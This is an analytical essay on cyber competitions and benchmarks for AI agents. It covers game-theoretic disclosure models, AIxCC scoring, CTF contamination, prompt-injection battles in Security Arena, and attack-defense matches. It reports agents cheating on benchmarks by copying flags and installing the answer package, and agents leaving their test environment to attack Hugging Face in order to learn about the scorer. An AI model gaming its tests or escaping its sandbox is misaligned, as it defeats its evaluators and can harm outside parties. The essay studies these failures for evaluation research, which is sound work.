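In *How Shall We Play a Game?*, Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues tried to replace such rough estimates with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Their co-author Giovanni Vigna had founded Shellphish. Their 2017 model mainly describes how states decide what to do with a secret software flaw, and they used the Cyber Grand Challenge as a test case.

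The version they solve has two players and one flaw that affects both. In each round, a player either knows about the flaw or does not, and cannot see whether the other player knows. A player who doesn't know can only wait. A player who knows has three options:

- It can attack, which brings a gain but gives the opponent a chance to detect the attack and reuse it.
- It can release a repair, which also discloses the flaw, so the opponent can work backwards from the repair to an attack.
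- It can keep the flaw secret for later, at the risk that the opponent discovers it independently.

The model describes each player's skill by its chance of finding the flaw in a given round, its chance of catching and reusing an attack, how fast it can repair all its machines, and how many rounds it needs to turn a repair into an attack. The model also specifies what each player gains by attacking, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. Both players know all these figures, but neither knows what the other has found.

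Players form beliefs from these figures. Let b be the probability that the opponent already knows about the flaw, p the chance that it finds the flaw this round, and q the chance that it catches an attack. The updated probability is

- 1 − (1 − b)(1 − p) if the player does not attack,
- 1 − (1 − b)(1 − p)(1 − q) if the player attacks.

Suppose b is 0, p is 0.5 and q is 0.9. The opponent then has a 50% chance of knowing about the flaw by the next round if the player holds back, and a 95% chance if the player attacks.

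Bao and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Their program works backwards from the last round. At each stage it chooses the action with the best result for the player, assuming the opponent's most damaging reply and counting both the immediate gain and the expected value of later rounds. The computation took seconds for games of up to 50 rounds.

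Earlier models allowed each player a single choice between attacking and disclosing, and in one of them, at least one player should always attack. The result changes when players can make a sequence of moves. In one example, a player gains only 1 from each attack while its opponent gains 20, and the opponent is very likely to reuse any attack it sees. But the weaker player can repair its machines much faster, so its best plan is to disclose the flaw, repair its own machines, and attack two rounds later, while the opponent is still partly exposed.

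In another example, neither player ever attacks. The player more likely to find the flaw would gain little by attacking and could lose heavily if the opponent reused the attack, so it discloses the flaw. By the time the opponent has derived an attack from the repair, no vulnerable machines remain. This outcome depends on attacks being reusable and on both players repairing their machines quickly. When Bao and colleagues removed the ability to reuse attacks, both players attacked as soon as they found the flaw. When they kept reuse but made one player slower to repair its machines, the other player attacked.

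### Would the model have changed the result?

To apply the model to the final, Bao and colleagues replaced its rewards with the contest's scoring formula. They treated each service as a separate game between Shellphish and a single opponent representing the other six teams. Under this scoring, one side's gain did not equal the other's loss, so they calculated the equilibrium only for the current round.

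They first estimated the players' skills from the first 80 rounds and tested the model on the remaining rounds, which involved 11 services. Using the model, Shellphish would have scored 40,733 on these services instead of 38,599, doing better on five and worse on none. They then estimated the skills from the first 15 rounds and recalculated the score for the whole final. Shellphish's total would have risen from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place and another $250,000. Some of the improvement came from withdrawing repairs once their effect on availability was known.

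The increase is 14,091 points, but most of it did not require game theory. Team Shellphish recalculated its score as if it had never repaired anything and got 267,065, about 90% of the same improvement. It also tried a simple rule of repairing a service only after launching its own attack on it, because rivals might then steal the attack. This gave 271,506 points, more than both Mayhem's winning score and the model's result. These calculations differ in their details, so small gaps between them mean little. But they all suggest that Shellphish's main mistake was repairing too much, which a team could have corrected without calculating an equilibrium.

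The skill estimates are also uncertain. Contestants broke an average of about 26% of the services in play per round in the first 15 rounds and about 17% after that, and nobody broke anything in rounds 38 and 39. A system that relied on the early rounds would have overestimated the danger later on. Measurement error could matter too, since identical, unrepaired services received slightly different availability scores depending on which team ran them.

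All of these recalculations keep the rivals' moves as they were in 2016. With fewer repairs, Mechanical Phish would have been easier to attack and its rivals would have scored more, but this alone probably would not have dropped it from second place. To close the gap, Xandra would have needed about 195 more successful attacks, all against Mechanical Phish, and Xandra made only 214 against all its rivals in the whole final. The rivals could have hurt Mechanical Phish more by changing their behaviour. If they had noticed that it was leaving its services unrepaired, they could have concentrated their computing power on finding flaws in those services. However, if Mechanical Phish had held back some of its attacks, its rivals would have had fewer to copy, which would have helped it.

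Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out deception, limited computing resources and irrational play. The final had all three, if we count systems that kept failed repairs or discarded working attacks as playing irrationally. A decoy like Rubeus's works by making an opponent misjudge what it can exploit. The model can't represent that mistake because both of its players know each other's true abilities.

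Many of the systems in this final followed rules that took little account of their opponents, so assuming that the rivals would have played the same way regardless of Mechanical Phish's repair policy is easier to defend here than in most contests. Recalculating the scores on that assumption can give a reasonable idea of how a better policy would have done against those six systems. The same policy could have scored much less against opponents that watched Mechanical Phish and changed their play.

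## What did the AI Cyber Challenge measure without attacks between teams?

The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge could not respond to one another, so there is no need to guess how rivals would have reacted to a different policy. This should make the scores easier to compare than those from 2016, but the ranking still depended heavily on factors other than skill at finding and repairing flaws.

### Real software with planted flaws

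Each task in the 2025 final was a copy of a real open-source project written in C or Java, such as the download tool curl or the PDF library PDFBox. The organisers had planted flaws in most of the copies. Zhang and colleagues count 48 scored tasks from 24 projects, which ranged from 16,000 to 4.9 million lines of code. The tasks contained 63 planted flaws, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Systems could also earn points for flaws that nobody had planted.

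Every scored task came with at least one harness, a small program that passes input to part of the software. A proof of vulnerability counted only if it reliably crashed the software through a harness. In 16 of the tasks, a system had 12 hours to search the whole project. The other 32 allowed six hours and counted only flaws that a recent change had introduced or exposed. The organisers released the tasks in seven phases over about 143 hours. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models.

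Trail of Bits commented on the draft rules in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024), calling the design much more realistic than the Cyber Grand Challenge. But the company objected that language models might remember published flaws if the organisers reused them, and that teams could tune their systems to the projects if they knew them in advance. For the final, the organisers wrote mostly new flaws modelled on old ones and kept the projects secret until play began.

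The organizers did not adopt a third suggestion, to score repaired programs on speed and memory use. A repair that made a program 10% slower lost points in 2016 but could earn full points in 2025 if the program passed its functional tests.

### Points for speed and accuracy

DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) lists four kinds of submission that earned points:

- A proof of vulnerability was worth up to 2 points.
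- A repair was worth up to 6.
- An assessment of a bug report was worth up to 1. During the final the organisers sent out 13 reports, each claiming that a certain place in the code had a certain flaw. Eight were true and five were false, and a system had to decide which.
- A bundle was worth up to 7. It linked a proof, a repair and a bug report, or any two of them, that concerned the same flaw.

A bundle earned half the combined value of its proof and repair, plus up to 3 points for a correct link to a report. If any link was wrong, the bundle's value became negative. Zhang and colleagues say the largest possible loss was 7 points, but the guide's formula sets the report bonus to zero for an incorrect bundle, which would limit the loss to 4.

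The first three kinds lost value steadily, down to half at the deadline:

time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

Suppose a system submits a proof and a working repair three hours into a 12-hour task, and bundles them correctly. The time factor is 0.5 + 9/24 = 0.875. The proof earns 1.75 points, the repair 5.25 and the bundle 3.5, for a total of 10.5.

DARPA then multiplied the points for each task by an accuracy multiplier:

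accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the total number of accurate and inaccurate ones. Proofs that didn't reproduce a crash counted as inaccurate, as did repairs that fixed nothing or were redundant. Duplicate proofs didn't count either way. Repairs that failed a functional test didn't either, because developers also revise a repair after a failed test.

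- At r = 0.9, the multiplier is 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999, so the system loses 0.01% of its points.
- At r = 0.5, it is 1 − 0.5⁴ = 0.9375, a loss of about 6%.
- At r = 0.4, it is 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.8704, a loss of about 13%.

An accurate system therefore lost almost nothing by guessing. If a system had nine accurate submissions out of ten on a task, worth 20 points in all, one more wrong repair would lower its score by about 0.02 points, while a correct one would be worth at least 3 points even at the deadline. Submitting a doubtful repair would raise its expected score even if the repair had only a one-in-a-hundred chance of working. For a system with five accurate submissions out of ten, one more mistake would lower the score by about half a point.

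Teams had to decide how to handle such trade-offs before play began. Shellphish's system held each repair back for at least an hour in case one repair covered several proofs. The delay lost the team at least half a point per repair in a six-hour task and at least a quarter of a point in a 12-hour one. The system from the team All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain waited until half the time had passed before it sent a repair that it could not test against a proof, which lost a quarter of the repair's value. Team Atlanta's and Trail of Bits' systems judged a bug report only when they had a matching proof, so they could never earn the points for rejecting a false report.

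Zhang and colleagues say the contest tested strategy as well as research and engineering. In these examples, strategy means using the clock and the scoring formula well, and none of the decisions depended on what a rival was doing.

### Testing repairs with rivals' proofs

The rules connected the teams in one way, by testing each team's repairs in the final against every team's proofs. In the 2024 semifinal, a team could submit a repair only for a flaw that it had proved itself, which disadvantaged systems that were good at repairing flaws but poor at finding them. For the final, the organisers collected the proofs from all seven teams after each task's deadline, added their own, and grouped them by the flaw they exploited. A repair scored only if it stopped every proof in the group for that flaw.

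A rival's discovery could hurt a team or help it. DARPA gives an example with four systems, A to D. For one flaw, the organisers hold five proofs: one from A, two from B, one from D and one of their own. A's repair might stop A's own proof but still fail because D reached the flaw in a way that A had not considered. For another flaw, the only proof comes from C. If C had missed that flaw, a rival's repair of it would have earned nothing, because the organisers could not have tested the repair.

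Stronger rivals made the test harder, but teams still could not adapt to each other's work. D produced its proof without seeing A's repair, and A could not revise the repair afterwards because the deadline had passed. The nearest precedent is the Cyber Grand Challenge's 2015 qualifier, but rivals' attacks there could take at most half a point off the security term, while in 2025 one proof from a rival could make a repair worthless.

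A system could have used this rule against its rivals by submitting many different proofs of the same flaw, all of which their repairs would have had to withstand. Duplicate proofs did not lower a team's accuracy, but only the last one scored, so each extra proof slightly lowered the team's score through the time factor. According to Zhang and colleagues, all seven systems instead filtered out duplicates and submitted each new proof as soon as they could. DARPA had also threatened to disqualify teams that exploited the scoring without dealing with flaws, which may have deterred them.

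### Why the organisers left out mutual attack

DARPA's scoring guide gives no reason for dropping attacks between teams, but it states that the contest was meant to serve open-source maintainers and contributors. The reason may be that a maintainer publishes one fix for everyone who uses a program, so having seven teams each defend a private copy would not have reflected a maintainer's work.

Zhang and colleagues, who include staff of Kudu Dynamics, one of the organisers, write that the competition left out attacks between teams because the first large contest of its kind had to limit its scope. They suggest letting systems attack each other's repairs in a future edition. They do not cite any bad experience with mutual attack in 2016 as a reason for leaving it out.

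### The scores

Team Atlanta came first with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second, and won $4 million. Trail of Bits won $3 million, and Theori won $1.5 million for third place. The scores, penalties and spending in the table come from Zhang and colleagues. The accuracy figures come from *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, presented at DEF CON by Andrew Carney, DARPA's programme manager. The spending figures are minimums because the records are incomplete.

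| Team | Final score | Accurate submissions | Points lost to inaccuracy | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 91% | 0.4 | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 89% | 0.6 | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 44% | 16.3 | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 54% | 13.5 | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 95% | 0.1 | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 89% | 0.3 | $39,800 |
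| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 43% | 1.1 | $7,800 |

Theori lost second place because of the accuracy multiplier. Before the penalty it had 227.0 points, against 220.0 for Trail of Bits. The penalty put it 8.7 points behind, which meant $1.5 million less in prize money. DARPA applied the multiplier to each task separately, so repeated mistakes on one task did not reduce the points from the others. Theori's overall accuracy was 44%, and a single multiplier on its whole score would have taken away more, about 21.6 points.

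Team Atlanta attributes Theori's many inaccurate submissions to a difference in policy. Team Atlanta's system submitted a repair only after checking that it stopped a proof, while Theori's also submitted repairs that it had no proof to test against, three of which were correct. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori's invalid repairs came in bursts on one or two tasks, and they suspect that the system was producing repairs in parallel without properly filtering out duplicates. The multiplier penalizes inaccurate submissions equally whether they result from a deliberate risk or a software problem, so the penalty is poor evidence of how well Theori's system judged risk.

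### Fifty-four flaws out of how many?

At the announcement in August 2025, Carney reported that the systems had together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%). An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) later reduced the total to 63, citing only "further review". This raised the shares to 86% and 68%, although the number of flaws found and repaired had not changed. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, but DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast episode from late September, still gives 70.

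The corrected page also wrongly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws that teams had identified. The 43 repaired flaws are 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 identified. For genuine flaws, DARPA announced 18 found and 11 repaired, while Zhang and colleagues list 25 found and 12 repaired.

These totals pool all seven systems, so a flaw counts as found if any one of them found it. DARPA also compares the totals with the semifinal, in which teams found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%. Better systems probably explain part of the rise, but the two rounds are not closely comparable. The semifinal drew on only five projects, and teams could score for a repair only if they had proved the flaw themselves.

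### Systems that stopped partway

Team Atlanta was ahead late in the second of the seven phases, but it built most of its lead after its closest competitors had stopped running. Trail of Bits' system had no points or recorded activity after the third phase, and Theori's had none after the fourth. Lacrosse's system ran out of resources and crashed after producing more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. 42-b3yond-6ug's system earned the second-highest score for proofs, 70.1 points, but only 14.2 for repairs because of a bug in the part that submitted them. Team Atlanta's winning system also failed on every task built from Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

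To see how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues tested simpler tools on them after the contest. One was an ordinary fuzzer, a program that automatically tries many inputs until something breaks. They ran it three times, with 16 processor cores per harness and up to six hours per run, and counted a flaw as findable if any run found it. The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. They also tested two basic repair programs that used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, giving each program a ready-made proof of every flaw. One produced valid repairs for 31 flaws and the other for 33. Reviewers had to check the repairs by hand because some passed the automatic tests but were still wrong.

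Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that just applied such basic methods reliably would have finished in the top three. This is an estimate, since nobody entered such a system, and the laboratory conditions were easier than the contest. The fuzzer ran only on harnesses known to lead to a flaw, whereas a contestant might have had to divide its effort among 50, and the repair programs did not have to find the flaws first. However, the seven systems together found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, mostly by using language models to work out what form the input had to take. So the contest did test more than basic methods, but a system could score well without going far beyond them.

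Systems missed many easy flaws for reasons that had little to do with analysing software. Preparing the network tool Wireshark for testing produced 47 programs of about 455 megabytes each, which filled some systems' disks or memory. One flaw in systemd, a component of many Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each proof 100 times, but some contestants' systems ran it only once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof.

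The timing of the tasks made reliability even more important. The organisers made most of the flaws in Wireshark easy to find because they wanted to test repairs there, and they released those tasks in the third phase and later. A system that stopped early therefore missed some of the easiest points in the contest.

Some of the people who wrote this analysis have a stake in it, including Taesoo Kim, who led Team Atlanta, and staff of Kudu Dynamics. The fuzzer and one of the repair programs also came from tools that Team Atlanta had developed. At least two authors checked each part of the technical analysis, and the finalists reviewed the passages about them. The scores come from the organisers' database, so any bias would affect the explanation of the ranking more than the ranking itself. The main finding is also not very flattering to the winner, since it attributes a large part of Team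 Atlanta's lead to other teams' breakdowns.

The activity logs are a bigger limitation. DARPA required teams to record how they used language models but let them choose how much else to upload, and some left things out to keep their systems fast. The order of the entries was also unreliable because each system ran many processes at once. As a result, Zhang and colleagues could usually tell that a system had missed a flaw but not why. The systems combined so many methods that even a complete log might not have been enough to identify which one was responsible for a success.

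### Is staying operational part of competence?

Team Atlanta made robustness its first priority. It built three separate systems for finding flaws and had them share as little as possible, so that if one failed, the others would keep working. Even so, a line of code made the system skip repairs to any file whose path contained "fuzz", because such files normally belonged to a harness. Hours before the deadline for changes, the team noticed that the organisers had put "ossfuzz" in the names of the projects in a test. Such names would have made the system skip every repair. The team fixed the line in time, and later found that no project in the final had such a name, so the bug would have done no harm.

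A crash is a valid result if the aim is to test whether a system can work for six days without help. DARPA wanted full autonomy, and a defender that fails on the third day leaves its software exposed from then on. But a crash removes most of the evidence needed to compare skill at finding and repairing flaws, because a stopped system scores zero on every later task, including those it could have solved easily. In ordinary use, somebody would restart it. The organisers also held the scored round only once, so the results can't distinguish a system that usually breaks down from one that was unlucky. DARPA quotes Carney as saying that the scoreboard accurately reflected performance in the contest but was "not an accurate representation of their potential or even capability today".

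The Java tasks allow a somewhat cleaner comparison because the organisers released all but one of the planted Java flaws in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. On these tasks, Team Atlanta scored 122.1 points, Theori 106.3 and Trail of Bits 63.8. Theori is well ahead of Trail of Bits, even after the accuracy penalty, and Team Atlanta's lead shrinks to about 15%. But this comparison leaves out the C tasks, and Team Atlanta's failure on Apache POI lowers its Java score.

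The scoring rule also affects how much a breakdown lowers a system's score. Mayhem broke down during the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge but still won because its untouched services kept earning points. In 2025, idle systems earned no points, and Mayhem might have lost under that rule. Organisers who want to measure skill and reliability separately could restart a crashed system and record the outage as a separate result, or run the whole contest several times and report how often each system finishes.

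## Do adapting opponents reveal what fixed tests miss?

The AI Cyber Challenge was live because its tasks were new to every system. A contest can also be live because an opponent learns during the match, or because rivals gain by harming each other, as they did in the Cyber Grand Challenge. These properties often occur separately, and they address different weaknesses of a fixed test. New tasks stop a system from scoring with remembered answers. An opponent that learns can find flaws the test's author never thought of. If rivals can harm each other, a system has to divide its effort between attack and defense without knowing what the others will do.

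Researchers have now tested language-model agents under all three conditions. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it run commands, use tools and work on a task over many steps.

### New tasks

Most fixed capture-the-flag tests for AI reuse tasks from past competitions. NYU CTF Bench, for example, uses tasks from 2017 to 2023. Players publish their solutions, so a model may have learned them in training (known as contamination), and an agent with web access can look them up during the test. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added a web search tool to an existing agent, D-CIPHER, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, and in 63 of them the agent copied the flag from an outside source. On one occasion, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the answers.

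CTFusion avoids published answers by entering agents in competitions that are still running. Giving every agent its own account would have added teams to the scoreboard and distorted the rankings. With a shared account, the first agent to solve a task would have marked it as solved for all the others. Lee and colleagues therefore put a program between the agents and the competition server. It presents the agents to the organisers as one team but keeps a separate record of each agent's progress. It forwards only the first correct flag for each task and checks any later answers itself.

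In 2025, two agents, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA, competed in five online competitions, with each agent running on three different models. An agent had up to three attempts at a task and could spend about $3 on each. On average, the six combinations solved 6.3% of the new tasks and 14.4% of the tasks in NYU CTF Bench.

Contamination could explain the gap, but the new tasks may also have been harder. CTFtime, a website that lists these competitions, gives the two sets broadly similar difficulty ratings, but it rates whole events rather than individual tasks. When Lee and colleagues told D-CIPHER to ignore anything it already knew about a benchmark task, its success rate with two of the models fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This is weak evidence of contamination, because the instruction could also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge. Lee and colleagues say they cannot separate the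 two causes.

The three models finished in the same order on both sets of tasks. If that held generally, a fixed test would overstate what models can do but still show which one is better. However, based on the published rates, the models solved only about 26, 22 and 18 new tasks in 352 tries each, so a few tasks could have changed the order.

The success rates are out of date, because the models tested were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) cites recent agents that would finish in the upper half of a live scoreboard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has its own capture-the-flag tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks.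 No model could complete tasks at that level before April 2025.

New tasks guard against remembered answers, but they don't give an agent an opponent. CTFusion's tasks didn't change in response to what an agent tried, and the program that kept the agents' progress separate also stopped them from affecting each other.

### An opponent that learns

A language model can mistake text it should only process for instructions it should follow. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) introduces Security Arena, a benchmark built around this weakness. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model does a job such as reviewing conference papers or drafting replies to customers. An attacking model controls part of the text the defender reads and tries to make it break a rule. An automatic check decides whether the attack succeeded, for example by searching the defender's answer for a secret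 password.

A battle lasts up to 15 rounds and ends when the attacker first succeeds. After each round, the attacker sees its attempt, the defender's reply and the scorer's judgment. The defender starts every round with no memory of the earlier ones, as if the attacker had opened a new session for each attempt. In the standard version, therefore, only the attacker can adapt.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played attacker and defender against every model, including itself, in 945 battles total. The table shows the share of battles that attackers won against each defender, depending on how many rounds count.

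| Rounds counted | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

All three defenders look almost perfectly secure after one round, but after 15 rounds attackers have beaten Gemini about twice as often as Opus, and their success rates are still rising.

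The rise doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything, because 15 attempts give more chances than one. Suppose an attacker never learned and succeeded in each round with the same probability as in the first, 3 in 945. Its chance of at least one success in 15 independent rounds would be

1 − (1 − 3/945)¹⁵ ≈ 4.7%,

which is less than half of the 11.4% that Jain and colleagues observed. But three successes are too few to pin down the first-round probability. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 0.9%, and at the upper end, 15 blind attempts would succeed about 13% of the time.

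Jain and colleagues compared attackers that remembered their earlier attempts with attackers that did not, using three scenarios. Both kinds had 15 tries per battle. Those with memory won 13 of 36 battles, and those without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, but 11 against zero would still be a large difference.

The benefit depended on which model had the memory. With it, Opus won 11 of its 18 battles as attacker and GPT-5.4 won two. GPT-5.4 may have been worse at learning from its failures, or less willing to attack, since models sometimes refuse this kind of task. The comparison also doesn't show whether the attackers learned from the defender's replies or from the scorer's feedback, because their memory included both.

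What the attackers learned applied mostly to the defender they had faced. Jain and colleagues took the recorded inputs from 62 successful battles and sent each sequence three times to all three defenders. The sequences worked again in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the original defender, but in only 44 of 372 (11.8%) against the others. Most of the recorded attacks come from battles against Gemini, the easiest model to beat. Weighting the original defenders equally gives rates of about 62.5% and 17.5%, still a wide gap.

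A fixed test made from attacks that worked on one model can therefore make a different model look safer than it is. In one clear exception, sequences that had beaten GPT-5.4 also beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials.

A single learning attacker also misses many successful inputs. For each defender, the three attackers together found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best of them did alone, although they also had three times as many battles. The choice of opponents affects the result, much as it did in the Cyber Grand Challenge.

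### When the defender remembers

Jain and colleagues also ran battles in which the defender could remember earlier rounds. With Opus attacking in three scenarios, the defender's memory cut the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 battles (57.4%) to 17 of 54 (31.5%). Rewriting the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with memory did not help, and the attacker won only eight of 54.

Nearly all of the improvement from memory came from a scenario in which the defender lists action items from a meeting. The attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18 in that scenario, but only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36 in the other two combined. The average improvement of 26 percentage points is therefore a poor guide to memory's effect in other scenarios.

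These battles are the closest Security Arena comes to a contest in which both sides adapt. In the standard version, an attacker needs to learn how the defender behaves but doesn't have to predict how the defender will change in response. That takes persistence and a good memory, but it is a narrower skill than strategic competence.

The 945 battles also did not measure whether defenders still handled harmless requests, the equivalent of availability in a cyber competition. A defender that refused every request would have had a perfect record. Jain and colleagues tested the handling of harmless requests in a separate open competition in March and April 2026, in which participants built attackers and defenders around the same small model, gpt-oss-20b. A language-model judge rated the responses, and the median team passed 96.6% of these requests on the first attempt. The team that was hardest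 to attack lost 5.7% of its battles and passed 96.7% of the harmless requests. It could therefore resist attacks without refusing everything, although the two sets of results may come from different versions of its software.

All the defenders in that competition ran on the same model, yet their loss rates ranged from about 6% to 32%. The software around a model can matter a great deal, so a result from such a contest reflects both the model and its software.

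### Rivals that attack each other

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 attack-defense matches between language-model agents on Hack The Box, a website for practising hacking. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to defend their own and break into the other team's. Each team had an attacking agent and a defending agent working at the same time. A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its own machine available.

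All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so the matches could not compare models. They were meant to test whether AI is better at attack or defense, and the answer depended on the success criterion. Across the 23 matches, teams had 46 chances to meet each criterion.

| Success criterion | Times met | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: broke into the rival's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defense: repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
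| Defense: also kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defense: also suffered no break-in | 7 | 15.2% |

Defense looks almost twice as successful as attack if one repair counts as success, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.02). When defenders also had to keep their services available, their success rate fell below the attackers', but the difference was no longer significant. The two rates may still differ, since the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'.

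The rates also measure different kinds of achievement, and none measures attack or defense alone. An attacker had to get past whatever the rival had done to protect its machine, while a defender could earn credit for repairing a flaw that nobody was attacking. Even under the strictest criterion, a defender counted as successful if it had made a repair and the attacker failed to find a way in, so it could benefit from its rival's incompetence.

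The match results suggest that the rivals had little effect on each other. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws, most often because neither team captured a flag and both kept their services running. A difference in captured flags decided only one of the 11 matches with a winner. In the other ten, the team with the higher availability score won. Balassone and colleagues report that defending agents often changed settings unrelated to any flaw, damaging their own services. Mechanical Phish had a similar problem in 2016, when it lost more points to its own repairs than it gained by attacking.

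Balassone and colleagues counted break-ins, repairs and points, but not how often an agent changed its plan in response to its rival. Such changes may have been rare, since in most cases nobody broke in and the match was over in 15 minutes. People also had to redirect agents that had lost focus or were struggling with a tool. The study shows that language-model agents can take part in a contest where they attack each other, but it provides little evidence about their strategic competence.

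When an attack failed, it was often unclear whether the defender had stopped it or the attacker had made a mistake. *ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) proposes a way to distinguish the two for attacks on language models. Its platform sends every attack to the target model, even if the defense has blocked it, so the organisers can see whether it would have worked. A language model judges the outcome. An attack-defense competition could do the same by also running each attack against an unrepaired copy of the service.

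Employees of Alias Robotics led the Hack The Box study, which tested the company's own agent software and ends by urging defenders to adopt it. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes the company's later 20-minute attack-defense matches on ten machines between its own model, alias1, and two competitors, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Another paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025), calls Jeopardy-style competitions "a solved game" for well-engineered agents and urges the security community to move to attack-defense. Alias Robotics stands to gain from demand for such agents, but AISI, which has no product to sell, has also concluded that tests without defenders are becoming too easy.

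### Networks with and without a defender

AISI reached that conclusion from its cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take people 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts in May. The newer version also completed AISI's other range, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts.

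The ranges AISI described in April had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. A model could therefore succeed by being noisy and persistent where a real attacker would have to be careful. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it planned new ranges with monitoring and real-time responses to intrusions.

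*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compares how well a language-model agent attacks networks with and without another such agent defending them. Without a defender, the attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals, depending on the network. With one, it achieved between 0% and 55%. In two test networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the attacker captured every flag when there was no defender and none against the most effective defensive set-up. On a more realistic network that imitates a company's, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attack to a third of its undefended speed.

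A test without a defender evidently overstates what an attacker could do on a defended network. It is less clear how much of the difference came from adaptation. The defenders watched for intrusions and responded to them, but they also secured the machines as a match began, which would have hindered an attacker even if they had done nothing afterward. A third condition, in which the same agent secures the network in advance and then does nothing more, could separate the two effects.

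One result suggests that responding well to an attacker is a separate skill from detecting one. On the company network, a smaller defending model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did. But alias2-mini failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also work for Alias Robotics or for partners, including the company that supplied some of the networks. They measure success by captured flags and compromised machines, so they would not detect a defender that protected a network by making it useless to its ordinary users. That problem reversed the comparison in the Hack The Box matches. The defenders also could not attack back, so they did not have to choose between attack and defense as every contestant did in 2016.

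Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect attack-defense tests to stay difficult because defenders will improve along with attackers. But this also makes scores from different years hard to compare. If an attacker's success rate stays at 50% for two years, both sides may have improved a great deal or neither may have improved at all. A fixed test avoids this ambiguity, so running one alongside would still be useful.

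### Learning about the scorer

An adaptive agent may learn about the test instead of the opponent. D-CIPHER did this when it found the benchmark's answers, and the attackers in Security Arena could study the scorer's feedback as well as the defender's replies.

The Cyber Grand Challenge took place in a sealed arena, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and not by stealing answers.

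A score that rises from round to round can mean that an agent understands its opponent or the scoring better. To tell which, organisers need a record of what the agent saw and did in each round, and a success criterion that remains valid even when an agent tries to meet it by any available means.

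## Why can cyber contests be scored automatically, and what does the scoring miss?

Cybersecurity comes closer than most fields to offering such a criterion, because the organisers build the entire contest environment. They write the secret, store it on a machine they control, and can compare any answer with the original in a fraction of a second, so nobody has to judge whether the attack was clever.

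### What makes success clear

People often call this kind of success "crisp", a word that covers five separate properties. The table shows how each one applies to a leaked secret, a repair, and a negotiated agreement, such as a two-year contract between a factory and a parts supplier.

| Property | Leaked secret | Repair | Negotiated agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine can check it | Yes | Partly | Only the signatures and terms |
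| It is hard to fake | If the secret is new and random | No | No |
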